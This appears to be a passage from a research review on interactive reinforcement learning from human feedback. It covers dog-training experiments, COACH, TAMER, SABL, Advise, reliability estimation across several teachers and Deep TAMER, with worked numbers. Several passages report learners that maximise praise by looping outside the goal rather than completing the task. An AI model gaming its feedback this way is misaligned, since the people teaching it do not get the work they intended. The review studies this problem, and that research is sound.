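If learners treat praise as a reward to collect, a sensible teacher should avoid giving feedback that lets them gain reward by going round in circles. *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) used this idea to test what people intend. In the task, a cartoon dog had to cross a yard of nine squares by following a path up and then across to a house, keeping off four garden squares. In the first experiment, 39 people saw each of the 24 possible moves in random order and responded on a scale from an electric shock (−1) to treats (+1), with scolding, doing nothing and praise in between.

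Suppose the dog takes three steps along the path, then returns to its starting square through the garden. A teacher who marks each move as right or wrong would approve of the three path steps and the step out of the garden, and disapprove of the two steps into and through it. The dog would then have received more approval than disapproval for ending up where it started. People's actual responses to this loop summed to +1.20 on average.

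The researchers also asked each person whether a dog would prefer various mixtures of punishment and reward to nothing. This let them count only the loops that the person would regard as worthwhile for the dog. Of the 39 people, 36 had created at least one such loop. In a repeat with 80 people, it made no difference whether the scale offered only physical responses, such as shocks and biscuits, or only verbal ones.

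People kept doing this even when the learner exploited it. In three further experiments, 540 people each taught one of six programs, which appeared on screen as a dog or a child. Four maximised feedback, and the other two inferred which policy the teacher had in mind, much as Advise does. All six learned to stay on the path, but only those two consistently went on into the house, while the others tended to stay outside collecting praise.

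All six programs could learn the task from a simulated teacher that rewarded entering the house and punished steps backwards or into the garden. The human teachers didn't try to stop the looping by reducing their praise for steps along the path. They also did worse at teaching the programs that were better at maximising reward.

These results are strong evidence against treating feedback as reward, at least when the task has no score of its own. They are weaker evidence for treating it as labels on actions. In the first experiment, 15 of the 39 people approved of correct moves and disapproved of incorrect ones. Another 16 approved of any step onto the path, even one leading away from the house. A program trained on the second group's responses, whether as labels or as ratings, would learn to stay on the path but not which way to follow it.

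People seem to understand punishment in a similar way. In *Punishment*, Sarin, Ho and colleagues found that people expect a punishment that conveys a message but imposes no loss to work as well as one that imposes a loss.

### The same step from a good dog and a bad one

Ho and colleagues also had people train a dog that followed a script and gradually improved. The trainers gave less praise for correct steps as the dog got better. Feedback from Cobot's most active users had also tapered off, but those users may have been tired or bored. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, designed an experiment whose results fatigue can't explain.

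Researchers recruited people online to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. They told each person that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and for two rounds it behaved accordingly. Bad dogs walked straight across the green squares, alright dogs took a detour, and good dogs took the shortest permitted route. In the third round every dog took the detour, so everyone was responding to the same first step.

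On a scale from −50 to 50, the average response to that step was +9.8 if the dog had been bad, −18.3 if it had been alright and −10.8 if it had been good. Only the group whose dog had been bad differed significantly from the others. MacGlashan and colleagues don't say how many people took part.

They propose that feedback resembles the advantage, an action's value minus the learner's current average in that state. Suppose that south, north and east have values of 2, 4 and 7 at the maze junction. The advantage of going north then depends on the learner's habits:

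| What the learner nearly always does | Advantage of going north | Feedback for going north |
|---|---|---|
| Goes south | 4 − 2 = +2 | Praise |
| Goes north | 4 − 4 = 0 | None |
| Goes east | 4 − 7 = −3 | Criticism |

A teacher who responds in this way praises a mediocre action while it improves on the learner's current behaviour, then criticises it once the learner does better. MacGlashan and colleagues call this strategy "policy shaping", but it is unrelated to the methods of that name in earlier sections. The teacher also gives more praise for larger improvements and less praise for the best action as the learner adopts it.

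The dog experiment only partly fits this account. Repeating a usual detour has an advantage of zero, yet the group responding to the dog that did this gave the harshest average feedback. Ho and colleagues found a mismatch in the other direction. After their scripted dog had performed perfectly for seven training days, the advantage of a correct step was zero, but 41 teachers still gave correct steps about +0.4 on a scale that ended at 1. People's feedback therefore depends on the learner's skill but doesn't equal the advantage.

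### How praise can unlearn a good action

Fading praise causes trouble for any program that stores the average response to each action. Suppose the teacher once gave +2 for going north, when that was an improvement, and later gave +4 for going east. The learner now goes east every time and the teacher falls silent. If the program counts silence as 0, the average for east drops to 2 after one silent visit and to 1.33 after two, which is below north's average of 2, so the learner goes back to north.

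The original TAMER skips silent steps, which prevents this failure. But if the teacher gives +1 for each of the next three steps east, the average drops to 1.75, which is also below 2, and the learner abandons the right action because the teacher praised it mildly.

MacGlashan and colleagues produced this effect with TAMER on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. The robot was supposed to stay still whenever a pink ball was in view and drive forward if only a cylinder was. They first taught it to stay with many rapid presses, which added up to a large total, and then taught it to drive towards the cylinder. When both objects were in view, the robot correctly stayed still. The teacher rewarded this with a single press, and the robot drove forward. The single press was far below the stored prediction for staying, so it lowered that prediction until driving forward had the higher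 value.

### If feedback is the advantage

MacGlashan and colleagues' COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) algorithm avoids this by changing the policy directly. In an ordinary actor-critic learner, the actor is the policy, and the critic estimates values and signals whether each step went better or worse than expected. In COACH, the teacher provides that signal instead.

The derivation starts from a standard result about policies with adjustable parameters θ (theta). Let ρ (rho) be the total discounted reward the learner can expect, measured by what the teacher wants, and let d(s) be how often it visits state s, with later visits discounted. The direction in which to change θ to increase ρ fastest is

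∇ρ = Σₛ d(s) Σₐ ∇π(s,a) Q(s,a)

The probabilities of the actions in a state always add up to 1, so if some rise, others must fall by the same total, and Σₐ ∇π(s,a) = 0. Subtracting the same number from every action value in a state therefore doesn't change the sum. If that number is the state's average value V(s), then Q(s,a) − V(s) is the advantage A(s,a). Since ∇π equals π times ∇log π, the expression becomes

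∇ρ = Σₛ d(s) Σₐ π(s,a) [ A(s,a) ∇log π(s,a) ]

The factors in front of the bracket describe how often the learner visits each state and takes each action there. The learner can therefore estimate the whole sum from experience, by computing the bracket for each step it takes. If the teacher's feedback f equals the advantage, the update is

θ ← θ + α f ∇log π(s,a)

On average, this moves the policy in the direction that increases ρ, and with suitable step sizes it converges to a policy that no small change can improve. Positive feedback always makes the action more likely, even when it is weaker than earlier praise, and silence leaves the policy unchanged. A teacher can therefore stop responding to something the learner has mastered without causing the learner to forget it.

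### When the equality fails

The same derivation shows that COACH can tolerate a teacher who adds any fixed amount to the feedback for every action in a state, because that amount cancels just as V(s) does. General encouragement is therefore harmless on average. But it makes learning less steady, because positive feedback reinforces whatever the learner has just done. A learner praised for a poor action early in training will repeat it for a while.

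Errors that differ between actions don't cancel. The 16 people who approved of every step onto the path responded in much the same way to steps forward and back, so on average COACH would get no information from them about which way to go. Praise for an action the learner hasn't yet taken also reinforces the wrong action, as it did in the kitchen.

Even a careful teacher can't compute the advantage exactly because, as MacGlashan and colleagues point out, the teacher would have to "peer inside" the learner and see its policy. In practice, people estimate the policy by watching the learner. In one of Ho and colleagues' experiments, 37 people judged the scripted dog's ability and its day-to-day improvement. Their ability ratings had an average correlation of 0.95 with the true values, compared with 0.44 for their improvement ratings. Feedback that depends on recent progress is therefore likely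 to be less accurate than feedback on current skill.

Showing teachers more of the learner's internal state doesn't always improve its performance. In *Using Informative Behavior to Increase Engagement in the TAMER Framework*, Li, Hung and colleagues (2013) had 51 people train a Tetris player. One group saw a graph of the learner's performance, another saw a graph of its uncertainty about each move, and a third saw neither. Both graphs led people to train for longer and give more feedback. The performance graph improved play. The uncertainty graph produced the most feedback, but learners trained with it played worse than those trained without a graph. Li and colleagues suggest that people try to improve whatever number they can see, and people could lower the uncertainty measure by giving any feedback, good or bad, in unfamiliar situations.

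### Five behaviours on a robot

MacGlashan and colleagues tested COACH on the TurtleBot, which chose one of five movements every 33 milliseconds. The teacher was a co-author with a game controller that sent −1, +1 or +4. To allow for reaction time, the program credited feedback to actions from at least six steps earlier, about 0.2 seconds. It also kept a fading record of previous actions, called an eligibility trace, so that one press could reinforce a whole sequence:

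e ← λe + ∇log π(s,a), then θ ← θ + α f e

λ (lambda) sets how quickly the record fades. For presses of ±1 it was 0.95, so an action's weight halved in under half a second. For +4 it was 0.9999, so an action from 30 seconds earlier still had about 91% of its original weight.

The robot learned five behaviours in less than two minutes each. Three were simple responses to the ball, such as following it or backing away from it. The fourth was travelling back and forth between the ball and the cylinder, and the teacher taught each half separately. For the fifth, the teacher used a technique from animal training. Once the robot had learned to follow the ball, the teacher used the ball to lead it to the cylinder, then gave a +4 to reinforce the whole approach. Afterwards the robot drove to the cylinder without the ball to lead it.

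TAMER learned the three simple behaviours but not the other two. It forgot some of what it had learned about the ball while learning about the cylinder, and it could not reinforce a long sequence with one press. The comparison was biased towards COACH because one of COACH's designers did the teaching and used strategies that suited it.

The robot version also adjusted its action preferences directly instead of following the gradient of the policy, which made it respond to feedback faster. The tests show that this kind of update can work quickly on a real robot, but the robot didn't use the exact rule that the derivation supports.

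### What a silence is worth

COACH, Advise and the original TAMER learn nothing from silence. That wastes information if the teacher is silent for a reason. Many dog trainers give treats for good behaviour and almost never punish, so an action that earns no treat was probably wrong. Silence means approval if the teacher comments only on mistakes.

Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, describe these habits with two numbers. The first, μ⁺, is the probability that the teacher stays silent after judging an action right, and μ⁻ is the same probability after judging it wrong. A third number, ε, is the chance of a misjudgement. The probability of silence is then

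- (1 − ε)μ⁺ + εμ⁻ if the action was right
- εμ⁺ + (1 − ε)μ⁻ if it was wrong

The algorithm SABL (strategy-aware Bayesian learning) keeps a probability that each action is the right one in each state. After every response, including silence, it multiplies each probability by the chance of that response if that action were the right one, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

Suppose the learner goes east, the four directions are equally likely to be right, the teacher says nothing, and ε = 0.1:

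| Teacher's habit | Chance of silence if east is right | Chance of silence if east is wrong | Probability that east is right, after the silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praises but rarely criticises (μ⁺ = 0.1, μ⁻ = 0.9) | 0.18 | 0.82 | 7% |
| Usually does both (μ⁺ = μ⁻ = 0.1) | 0.10 | 0.10 | 25% |
| Criticises but rarely praises (μ⁺ = 0.9, μ⁻ = 0.1) | 0.82 | 0.18 | 60% |

SABL needs to know the teacher's habit in advance, and the wrong assumption would reverse the meaning of every silence. A second version, I-SABL, infers the habit during training. Once praise and criticism have identified the right action in a few states, the program can see whether silence there tends to follow right actions or wrong ones. It gives each action the score

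u × (praises − criticisms) + v × silences

and chooses the action with the highest score. The difference in brackets is the label count from Advise, and u is proportional to the log-odds that a judgement is correct. The weight v is negative if the teacher seems mostly to praise, positive if the teacher seems mostly to criticise, and near zero if silence is equally common after both. The program alternates between estimating the habit and choosing the best actions until its policy stops changing.

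Loftin and colleagues tested both versions on volunteers who trained a cartoon dog to run towards approaching rats. The rats came from twelve positions, and the dog had to learn which of four directions to run for each. In the first study, 71 people finished training at least one dog. SABL learned every direction correctly in 53% of sessions, compared with 17% for a program that averaged feedback and ignored silence, and 19% for one that averaged feedback and counted silence as zero. SABL also ignored silence in this study, because it assumed that teachers praised and criticised equally often, so its lead came from how it used explicit feedback.

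In the second study, which did test the use of silence, I-SABL learned every direction in 50% of sessions and SABL in 23%. Only 26 people finished, and nearly everyone in this study had experience of training dogs, which makes silence after mistakes more likely. Across the two studies, teachers mostly praised and rarely criticised in 125 of 227 sessions, both praised and criticised in 93, and mostly criticised in 6. When Loftin and colleagues recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, teachers who saw the same dog did both in 151 of 178 sessions. I-SABL probably has a much smaller advantage with teachers who do both.

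Both algorithms also assume that a teacher's habit stays the same, which is false when the teacher praises less as the learner improves. With the praise-only numbers in the table, one "right" multiplies the odds in favour of an action by 9, but each silence divides them by about 4.6. Two silences after a mastered action therefore outweigh one earlier "right". I-SABL can partly correct for this by revising its estimate of the habit, but it keeps one estimate for the whole session, so it can't represent a teacher whose silence meant "wrong" at the start and "fine" by the end.

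### Advise with 26 human teachers

Cederborg and colleagues tested Advise with labels from 26 volunteers, who watched recorded Pac-Man games and pressed one key for a correct action and another for a bad one. The researchers used the version of Advise that allows several actions to be good, and assumed a consistency of 0.7. A Q-learner then played 1,000 games with each set of labels.

The volunteers were silent 30% of the time. After a first round with no guidance about silence, the researchers told half of them that Pac-Man would take silence to mean it had made no mistake. They told the other half that it would take silence to mean it could have done better. Each group then labelled mirror images of the same recordings, so that people wouldn't recognise them. The table shows the average score over the 1,000 games:

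| Source of labels | First board | Second board |
|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 426 | 354 |
| Simulated teacher | 444 | 372 |
| People, no guidance about silence | 462 | 413 |
| People told that silence means "good" | 447 | 371 |
| People told that silence means "bad" | 459 | 410 |

People did better than the simulated teacher on both boards, probably because they accepted winning strategies that it rejected. Telling people that silence meant approval made their labels less useful, perhaps because the instructions also asked them to press "correct" only when sure an action was the best.

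The researchers then reused the labels from the first round and varied only how the program interpreted silence. Treating it as "good" gave the best results, even with labels from people who had been told that silence meant "bad". This may be because people are silent when they are satisfied, but it could also be because the recordings were of the researchers' own games, which were much better than random play. Marking every recorded action as good produced a better learner than marking every one as bad. Any rule that favours recorded actions therefore helps in this setting, whatever the teachers meant. A learner that starts by moving at random would take far more bad actions that its teacher might give no feedback on.

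The volunteers also labelled recordings, and all their labels were available before learning began. The experiment is therefore evidence that Advise works with human judgements, including mistaken ones, but it couldn't show whether people change their labels as a learner improves.

In a follow-up, *Policy Shaping in Domains with Multiple Optimal Policies*, Sahni, Harrison and colleagues (2016) asked whether people approve of every good strategy. Ten graduate students judged a learner in a grid with two equally short routes, one beside pits. Six said they preferred the safer route and four had no preference.

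Tests with simulated teachers showed that approving of more than one route can slow learning. A teacher who approved of only the risky route brought the learner to the best score after about 109 attempts, compared with about 177 for a teacher who approved of both routes. But in a larger grid with wide corridors and many good routes, teaching a single path was slowest. The best way to label good alternatives therefore depends on the task, and people's tolerance of alternatives may not fully explain why they beat the simulated teacher in Pac-Man.

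More recent work looks at how people react when they don't press a button. *Towards Better Robot Learners* (Candon, 2025) proposes combining deliberate feedback with the non-verbal reactions people show while working with a robot. In AIhub's *Interview with Kate Candon* (2025), she mentions facial expressions, head-scratching, and setting aside an object the robot has just handed over. These signals require no extra effort from the teacher, but they are harder to interpret than a button press. Someone who sets an object aside may need it five minutes later, but a robot that took the gesture as a permanent "wrong" would learn never to hand it over.

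## How can a learner work out how far to trust its teachers?

Advise needs a value for C, the teacher's consistency, which a designer working with real teachers has to estimate. With several teachers, the designer needs a separate value for each one, and the learner uses these values to choose which labels to follow when the teachers disagree.

### Which errors average out

Teachers sometimes press the wrong button by accident. If these slips are independent, taking the majority of several labels reduces the error rate. At C = 0.8, a single label is wrong one time in five, the majority of three about one time in ten, and the majority of five about one time in seventeen.

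Asking a teacher again doesn't correct a systematic mistake, because the answer will be the same. In *Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Inaccurate Feedback*, Kessler Faulkner, Short and Thomaz describe a teacher who doesn't know how far a robot arm's joints can bend. The teacher's feedback is sound in most positions but steers the arm the wrong way near the joint limits. A single C for the whole task is therefore too low for most positions and too high near the limits. Another teacher's labels help only if that person knows how far the joints can bend.

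Fatigue makes C change over time. Suppose a teacher gives 100 labels at C = 0.9, then tires and gives 100 more at 0.6. The average, 0.75, is wrong for both halves, and more labels won't fix that unless the program gives the old ones less weight. *Interactive Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Teachers* (2021) treats short attention spans and misunderstood tasks as separate problems. It proposes making good use of feedback while inattentive teachers are present, and it estimates which states and actions inaccurate teachers label incorrectly.

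Two teachers may also each be consistent but disagree because they want different things. More labels then give a more precise measure of how much they disagree, but no basis for choosing whom to follow. Sabotage can be easier to handle than these problems, because a program that knows a saboteur reverses every label can recover the correct ones by reversing them back.

### What one label is worth

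In Advise, each label adds or subtracts a weight equal to the log-odds that the label is correct, ln(C/(1 − C)):

| Consistency C | Weight of one label |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.20 |
| 0.8 | 1.39 |
| 0.6 | 0.41 |
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.1 | −2.20 |

*Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills* (Yamagata, McConville and Santos-Rodríguez, 2021) extends this to several teachers by multiplying their feedback policies, which amounts to adding up the weights. Suppose one teacher with C = 0.9 calls east "right" and five teachers with C = 0.6 call it "wrong". The five objections add up to 2.03, less than the single approval's weight of 2.20, so the approval still wins. A sixth objection would change the result. Feedback from a teacher with C = 0.1 has as much weight as feedback from one with C = 0.9, but with the opposite sign.

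A single C assumes that praise and criticism are equally reliable, which is doubtful because many teachers lean towards praise. Suppose a generous teacher says "right" to 95% of good actions and 60% of bad ones. A "right" is then about 1.6 times as likely after a good action as after a bad one, while a "wrong" is 8 times as likely after a bad action as after a good one. It takes between four and five of this teacher's approvals to cancel one criticism. *On the Impossibility of Convex Inference in Human Computation* (Shah and Zhou, 2014) describes a "two-coin" model that allows for this by giving each person a separate accuracy for each true answer.

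### Guess the answers, grade the teachers, repeat

Expectation-maximisation (EM) estimates the best actions and each teacher's reliability together, starting with neither known. It grades each teacher by how often its labels match the current estimate of the best actions, then uses those grades to weight the labels and re-estimate the best actions. It repeats these two steps until the estimates stop changing.

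Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, applied EM to patient records, which contain errors of measurement. They showed that EM, which they called "slow but sure", could estimate each observer's error rates even when nobody knew the patient's true response. Their model gives each observer a table, now called a confusion matrix, with the probability of every possible answer for every possible truth. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) identifies the key assumption that the observers' answers are independent of one another once the true answer is fixed.

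Yamagata and colleagues adapted this idea to a learner that also receives environment reward. Let P be the current probability that an action is the best one in its state, and let h⁺ and h⁻ be the numbers of "right" and "wrong" labels that one teacher has given it. The new estimate of the teacher's consistency is the share of those labels that the program expects to be correct:

C ← [P × h⁺ + (1 − P) × h⁻] / (h⁺ + h⁻)

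The program then recalculates P from the labels, the new C and the learner's own policy, and repeats both steps. Suppose the learner can go only north or east, and its own experience gives east a probability of 0.7 of being best. A teacher has called east "right" eight times and "wrong" twice. The program starts at C = 0.5, so in the first round the labels have no influence on P:

| Round | Probability that east is best | New estimate of C |
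|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

The program does this for each state and action the learner meets and keeps a running average for each teacher. States with more labels count for more. So do states where the learner's action values are larger, because those values start near zero and grow with experience. Old estimates lose 2% of their weight at every update, so the average depends mostly on the last fifty or so. A teacher who gets tired therefore loses influence after a while.

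The loop gives poor estimates when it has very few labels. If the teacher in the example had given a single "right", the estimates would have been 0.70, 0.84 and 0.93, and would have kept climbing towards 1, the value for a perfect teacher. Erskine and colleagues replaced EM with variational inference, which keeps a probability distribution over each teacher's C instead of a single number. The designer can base the starting distribution on a reasonable guess about people, so that one label changes it only slightly.

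Yamagata and colleagues tested their method in the small Pac-Man game with eight simulated teachers, whose consistency (C) ranged from 0.2 to 0.9 and who each labelled about a fifth of the actions. The estimates for all eight approached the true values over 2,000 episodes. The learner improved faster than both a learner without teachers and one that assumed C = 0.8 for every teacher. In further runs with one teacher each, a consistency of 0.2 helped about as much as 0.8. The researchers suggest that a low C may mean that a teacher needs better instructions, or that the environment reward doesn't match what people want.

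### A crowd that is always wrong

The table above depends on the learner's estimate of 0.7. If that estimate had been 0.3, the same ten labels would have given C values of 0.38, 0.21 and 0.20, and the program would have concluded that north was best and the teacher usually wrong. With an estimate of 0.5, C always stays at 0.5.

The labels fit both accounts equally well, and this holds for any number of teachers choosing between two options. If the program swaps which option is best in every state and replaces each teacher's C with 1 − C, every label is exactly as probable as before. More labels therefore can't show which account is right.

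If each state offers at least three actions and exactly one is best, the program has a clue about how reliable a teacher is. A teacher who approves of one direction and rejects the other three can't be wrong every time, since that would make three directions best. The clue disappears when several actions can be good. According to Shah and Zhou, designers commonly assume instead that every person is right at least half the time, that the average person is, or that one particular person is.

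In the method of Yamagata and colleagues, environment reward settles the question through the learner's policy. The policy has to favour the right actions more often than the wrong ones before the estimates can go the right way, so the method is least dependable early in training or when reward is rare. Guo, Norman and Gerding (2022), in *MTIRL*, do without environment reward and assume that more than half of the teachers are better than chance. Their program gives each teacher a trust of

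(a + 1) / (a + b + 2)

where a is the evidence that the teacher has been right and b the evidence against. Everyone starts at 0.5. Suppose two teachers call the first action "right" and one calls it "wrong". A vote weighted by trust gives "right" two thirds of the total, a lead of one third over "wrong", and the program adds that third to a for the two in the majority and to b for the other. Their trust rises to 0.57 and the dissenter's falls to 0.43. As evidence accumulates, the program relies less on the weighted vote and more on a Bayesian calculation like the one in Advise.

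Guo and colleagues tried this on 1,000 yes-or-no questions with 50 simulated teachers, each of whom answered about one question in ten. The mixture was nearly always more accurate than simple majority voting, weighted voting or the Bayesian calculation alone. Voting did slightly better only when C was below 0.75 and all the teachers were equally reliable, so there were no differences between them to find.

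They then trained a learner in a 10 × 10 grid with cliffs, using five simulated teachers and no other reward. The program stored its judgement of each action and asked the teachers again with a probability that rose as its confidence fell. With an average C of 0.7, the learner came about 90% of the way to the best solution, compared with about 70% for a learner with a single teacher. Asking about every action took roughly ten times as many queries. Asking only once about each action left the learner stuck in loops, and training took almost twice as many steps when the average C was below 0.8.

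Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, apply the majority assumption to comparisons. Their teachers say which of two stretches of behaviour is better, and the program learns a reward model R from the answers, together with a trust value α for each teacher. The probability that a teacher prefers stretch A to stretch B is

1 / (1 + e^(−α[R(A) − R(B)]))

If A scores 2 points more than B, a teacher prefers A 88% of the time at α = 1, 50% at α = 0 and 12% at α = −1. Reversing the signs of the reward R and every α leaves these probabilities unchanged, but a learner trained on the reversed reward would try to do the opposite of what people want.

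Hosseini and colleagues steer the program towards the right sign by starting with equal trust in everyone and a reward model that gives every stretch the same score. The first update then follows whichever side has more members. If the reward model starts with large random scores instead, trust goes to the teachers who happen to agree with them. The table shows how often the program found the right sign in 200 runs with simulated teachers:

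| Four teachers | Starting from equal scores | Starting from large random scores |
|---|---|---|
| Three reliable, one random | 100% | 18% |
| Three reliable, one reversed | 100% | 36% |
| One reliable, three reversed | 0% | 62.5% |

The program that started from equal scores was tested with every possible mixture of ten teachers. It succeeded about 99% of the time as long as reliable teachers outnumbered reversed ones.

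The researchers also trained simulated robots with four teachers, one of whom reversed every answer. In a robot-arm task called Sweep-Into, the learner succeeded about 85% of the time. The same system without trust values almost never succeeded, and a method that filters out doubtful comparisons one by one succeeded about half as often as the full system. In a walking task with five teachers and only 500 comparisons, the learner scored 263 with two reliable teachers and three random ones. Replacing one of the random teachers with one who reversed every answer raised the score to 533. By 3,000 comparisons this advantage had disappeared, because the random errors had averaged out. Extra comparisons did not produce a similar improvement when most of the teachers reversed their answers.

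These results depend on the saboteur lying every time. If the saboteur reverses only a quarter or half of the answers, the program ends up with near-zero trust in that teacher and mostly ignores it.

Hosseini and colleagues warn against using negative trust where people have legitimately different values. Suppose three teachers don't mind if the robot crosses the flower bed and a fourth always objects. After enough of these disagreements, the program will count each of the fourth teacher's objections as a vote for crossing, which is worse than just outvoting that teacher.

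### Five copies of one opinion

The independence assumption fails when teachers share a misconception. *Snorkel* (2017), which describes a system for combining labels from many small programs, gives an extreme example with ten sources. Five always agree with each other and are right half the time. The other five make independent errors and are right 99% of the time. A model that assumes independence rates the five that always agree as 100% accurate and the five good sources as 50% accurate.

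The model goes wrong because it chooses the answers that best explain all the votes. If it treats the copies' vote as the truth, it explains five sources perfectly, and the other five seem to be guessing at random. If it treats the good sources' vote as the truth, it explains those five almost perfectly, but the copies, which appear independent, must then have guessed at random and still agreed with each other every time, which is very unlikely.

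Five maze teachers who studied the same faulty map have the same effect as one teacher who repeats a mistake. If all five label north as correct and the learner assumes a C of 0.8, their labels multiply the odds for north by 1,024. Estimating C can make this worse, because the learner treats agreement as evidence of reliability. At an estimated C of 0.95, the factor is about 2.5 million. A sixth teacher with an accurate map disagrees with the others, so the learner gives its labels less weight. Environment reward could eventually expose the mistake, but with odds this high the learner will rarely try the other directions.

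*Snorkel* deals with the problem by searching the votes for sources that depend on one another. This search needs no true answers, but the sources must label many of the same items, whereas the teachers in Hosseini and colleagues' study each compared different stretches. The simulated teachers in the tests by Yamagata, Guo and Hosseini and their colleagues made their errors independently, so those results don't show how well the methods work when teachers share misconceptions.

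The agreement test that Xiao and colleagues use doesn't protect against a teacher's consistent mistakes either, because all their networks learn from the same labels and will agree on those mistakes. Their interface does let the teacher avoid some guesses by answering "cannot tell", and the program leaves those answers out of the training data.

### Checking labels against the score

Another way to catch a consistent mistake is to see what happens after the learner takes the action. REPaIR, a method by Kessler Faulkner and colleagues, records the highest total score of any attempt that included a given action in a given state. It then rescales that score so that the lowest score on record is 0 and the highest is 1. The result is the learner's trust in a "right" label for the action, and 1 minus the result is its trust in a "wrong" label. The learner keeps labels with high trust, reverses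 those with very low trust and discards the rest.

Suppose the recorded scores run from −30 to 90, and no attempt that included a certain action scored more than −10. Trust in "right" is then 20/120, or 0.17, and trust in "wrong" is 0.83. With the thresholds of 0.05 and 0.35 that the researchers chose for Advise, the program keeps a "wrong" and discards a "right".

This rule can fail when the learner makes a small mistake. If the learner takes one pointless step back and then forward again in an otherwise perfect attempt, it loses 2 points and scores 88. Trust in a "wrong" for the step back is then 2/120, or about 0.02, so the program turns a correct criticism into praise. It would also turn a teacher's criticism of crossing the flower bed into praise, since the highest-scoring attempts all cross it. Kessler Faulkner and colleagues state that the method needs a correct environment reward.

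They tested REPaIR on a simulated task of sorting six objects into two bins. A simulated teacher gave correct labels in some states and wrong ones in all the others. Each learner with REPaIR used a trust setting of 0.8, and the researchers compared it with the same learner without REPaIR at ten different settings. The table shows how many of the ten it significantly beat and how many significantly beat it:

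| Method that received the labels | 0% of states correct | 40% correct | 80% correct | 100% correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advise | Beat 5, lost to 4 | Beat 10, lost to 0 | Beat 5, lost to 2 | Beat 6, lost to 3 |
| Control sharing | Beat 7, lost to 2 | Beat 8, lost to 0 | Beat 0, lost to 4 | Beat 3, lost to 5 |
| Action biasing | Beat 7, lost to 2 | Beat 10, lost to 0 | Beat 3, lost to 3 | Beat 1, lost to 6 |

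REPaIR was most useful when the labels were a mixture of right and wrong, which no single trust setting can describe. When every label was correct, checking them mostly made control sharing and action biasing less effective. A designer who already knows how good the teacher is should set the trust to match and use the labels unchanged.

The researchers also ran the method on a real robot arm that learned to grasp a cup. The teacher was a camera system, not a person. It gave positive feedback whenever the gripper moved closer to the cup, but the arm completely blocked its view in a quarter of the positions. Over five runs, Advise with REPaIR collected an average total of 1,788 points, compared with 1,680 for Advise at C = 0.8 and 1,027 at C = 0.2. The differences were not statistically significant.

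### Letting results choose the method

*Learning Shaping Strategies in Human-in-the-loop Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2018) describes a program that learns which way of using feedback currently earns the most environment reward, without estimating the teacher's reliability. It has four methods to choose from: action biasing, control sharing, reward shaping and Q augmentation. It picks one for each episode, and methods with better records are more likely to be picked. After the episode, it updates all four records, each in proportion to how likely that method would have been to choose the same actions.

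Their tests with simulated teachers show why a fixed choice is risky. In cart-pole, with feedback at every step and C = 0.5, all four methods did worse than a learner with no teacher, and control sharing never settled on a policy. At C = 0.51, reward shaping was already slightly better than having no teacher. With labels this poor, action biasing and control sharing did far worse than the other two methods because they apply feedback, including its errors, directly to the choice of action. Knox and Stone had found that feedback works best when used this way. Reward shaping and Q augmentation had trouble when each label was worth 100 points instead of 10, even though the teacher made few mistakes.

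The adaptive program can also adjust when a teacher changes. In one test, the researchers added ordinary Q-learning as a fifth option and, at episode 200, made the other four methods give wrong guidance. The program detected the fall in reward and adapted.

Ten volunteers then taught the learner for five runs each. A run took 1 to 1.5 hours, and the volunteers gave feedback on about 1% of the steps, mostly early in training. In Pac-Man, the adaptive program did better than any single method and chose action biasing most often until the learner's policy had settled. In cart-pole, people found it harder to judge the continuously moving pole. The single methods did only slightly better there than learning with no teacher, and the program chose all four about equally often.

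## How well do these methods work with real people on harder tasks?

Most of the learners described so far worked with a grid of squares or a few numbers, such as a car's position and speed. A learner that works from a game screen or a robot's camera receives tens of thousands of numbers at every step and has to apply the teacher's feedback to images the teacher never judged. Large neural networks can do this, but they usually need far more examples than one person can give in a sitting.

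### Fifteen minutes of Bowling

In *Deep TAMER*, Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017) addressed this problem in the Atari game *Bowling* by training most of the network before people gave any feedback. They used an autoencoder, a pair of networks in which one compresses an image and the other rebuilds it. They trained it on screens from random play, so the first network learned to reduce two consecutive screens from 51,200 numbers to 100. They then froze that network, so people's feedback only had to train a small network on top, with two layers of 16 units and one output for each of the four actions.

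The program also reused feedback by storing each press with the actions it might have referred to. The network learned from each new press when it arrived and from the stored presses every 10 steps. People pressed about once every 25 steps, so in 100 steps the network made about four updates from new presses and ten from stored ones. However, a teacher whose standards have risen can't withdraw the old presses.

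Deep TAMER also changed how a press corrects the model. The original TAMER compared each press with a weighted average of its predictions for recent actions. If two actions have equal credit and predictions of 0.9 and −0.5, the average is 0.2, and a press of +1 raises both predictions by the same amount. Deep TAMER gives each action its own penalty, w[Ĥ(s,a) − h]², where h is the press and w is the probability that the press referred to that action. The prediction of −0.5 then gets nearly all of the correction because it is much further from +1.

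Nine people each played two games, practised teaching for 10 minutes and then taught a new learner for 15. After 7 minutes the learners' average score passed that of their teachers, and after 15 minutes it passed that of a professional game tester. Six of the nine people trained a learner that played better than they did. Two standard deep-learning methods without a teacher learned nothing useful in 15 minutes. Published scores for such methods after days of training ranged from 35 to 70 out of a possible 270.

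The original TAMER also failed, but in this test it used a linear model of the raw screen images. The comparison shows that such a model is too simple for this game, but not how much the pre-training, the stored feedback and the new penalty each contributed.

The assumed delay between action and press also affected performance. People tended to wait until the pins fell, 2 to 4 seconds after the throw, before pressing. Learners did better when the program spread credit evenly over roughly the last 4 seconds than when it concentrated it within the last second.

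### Fifty untrained teachers

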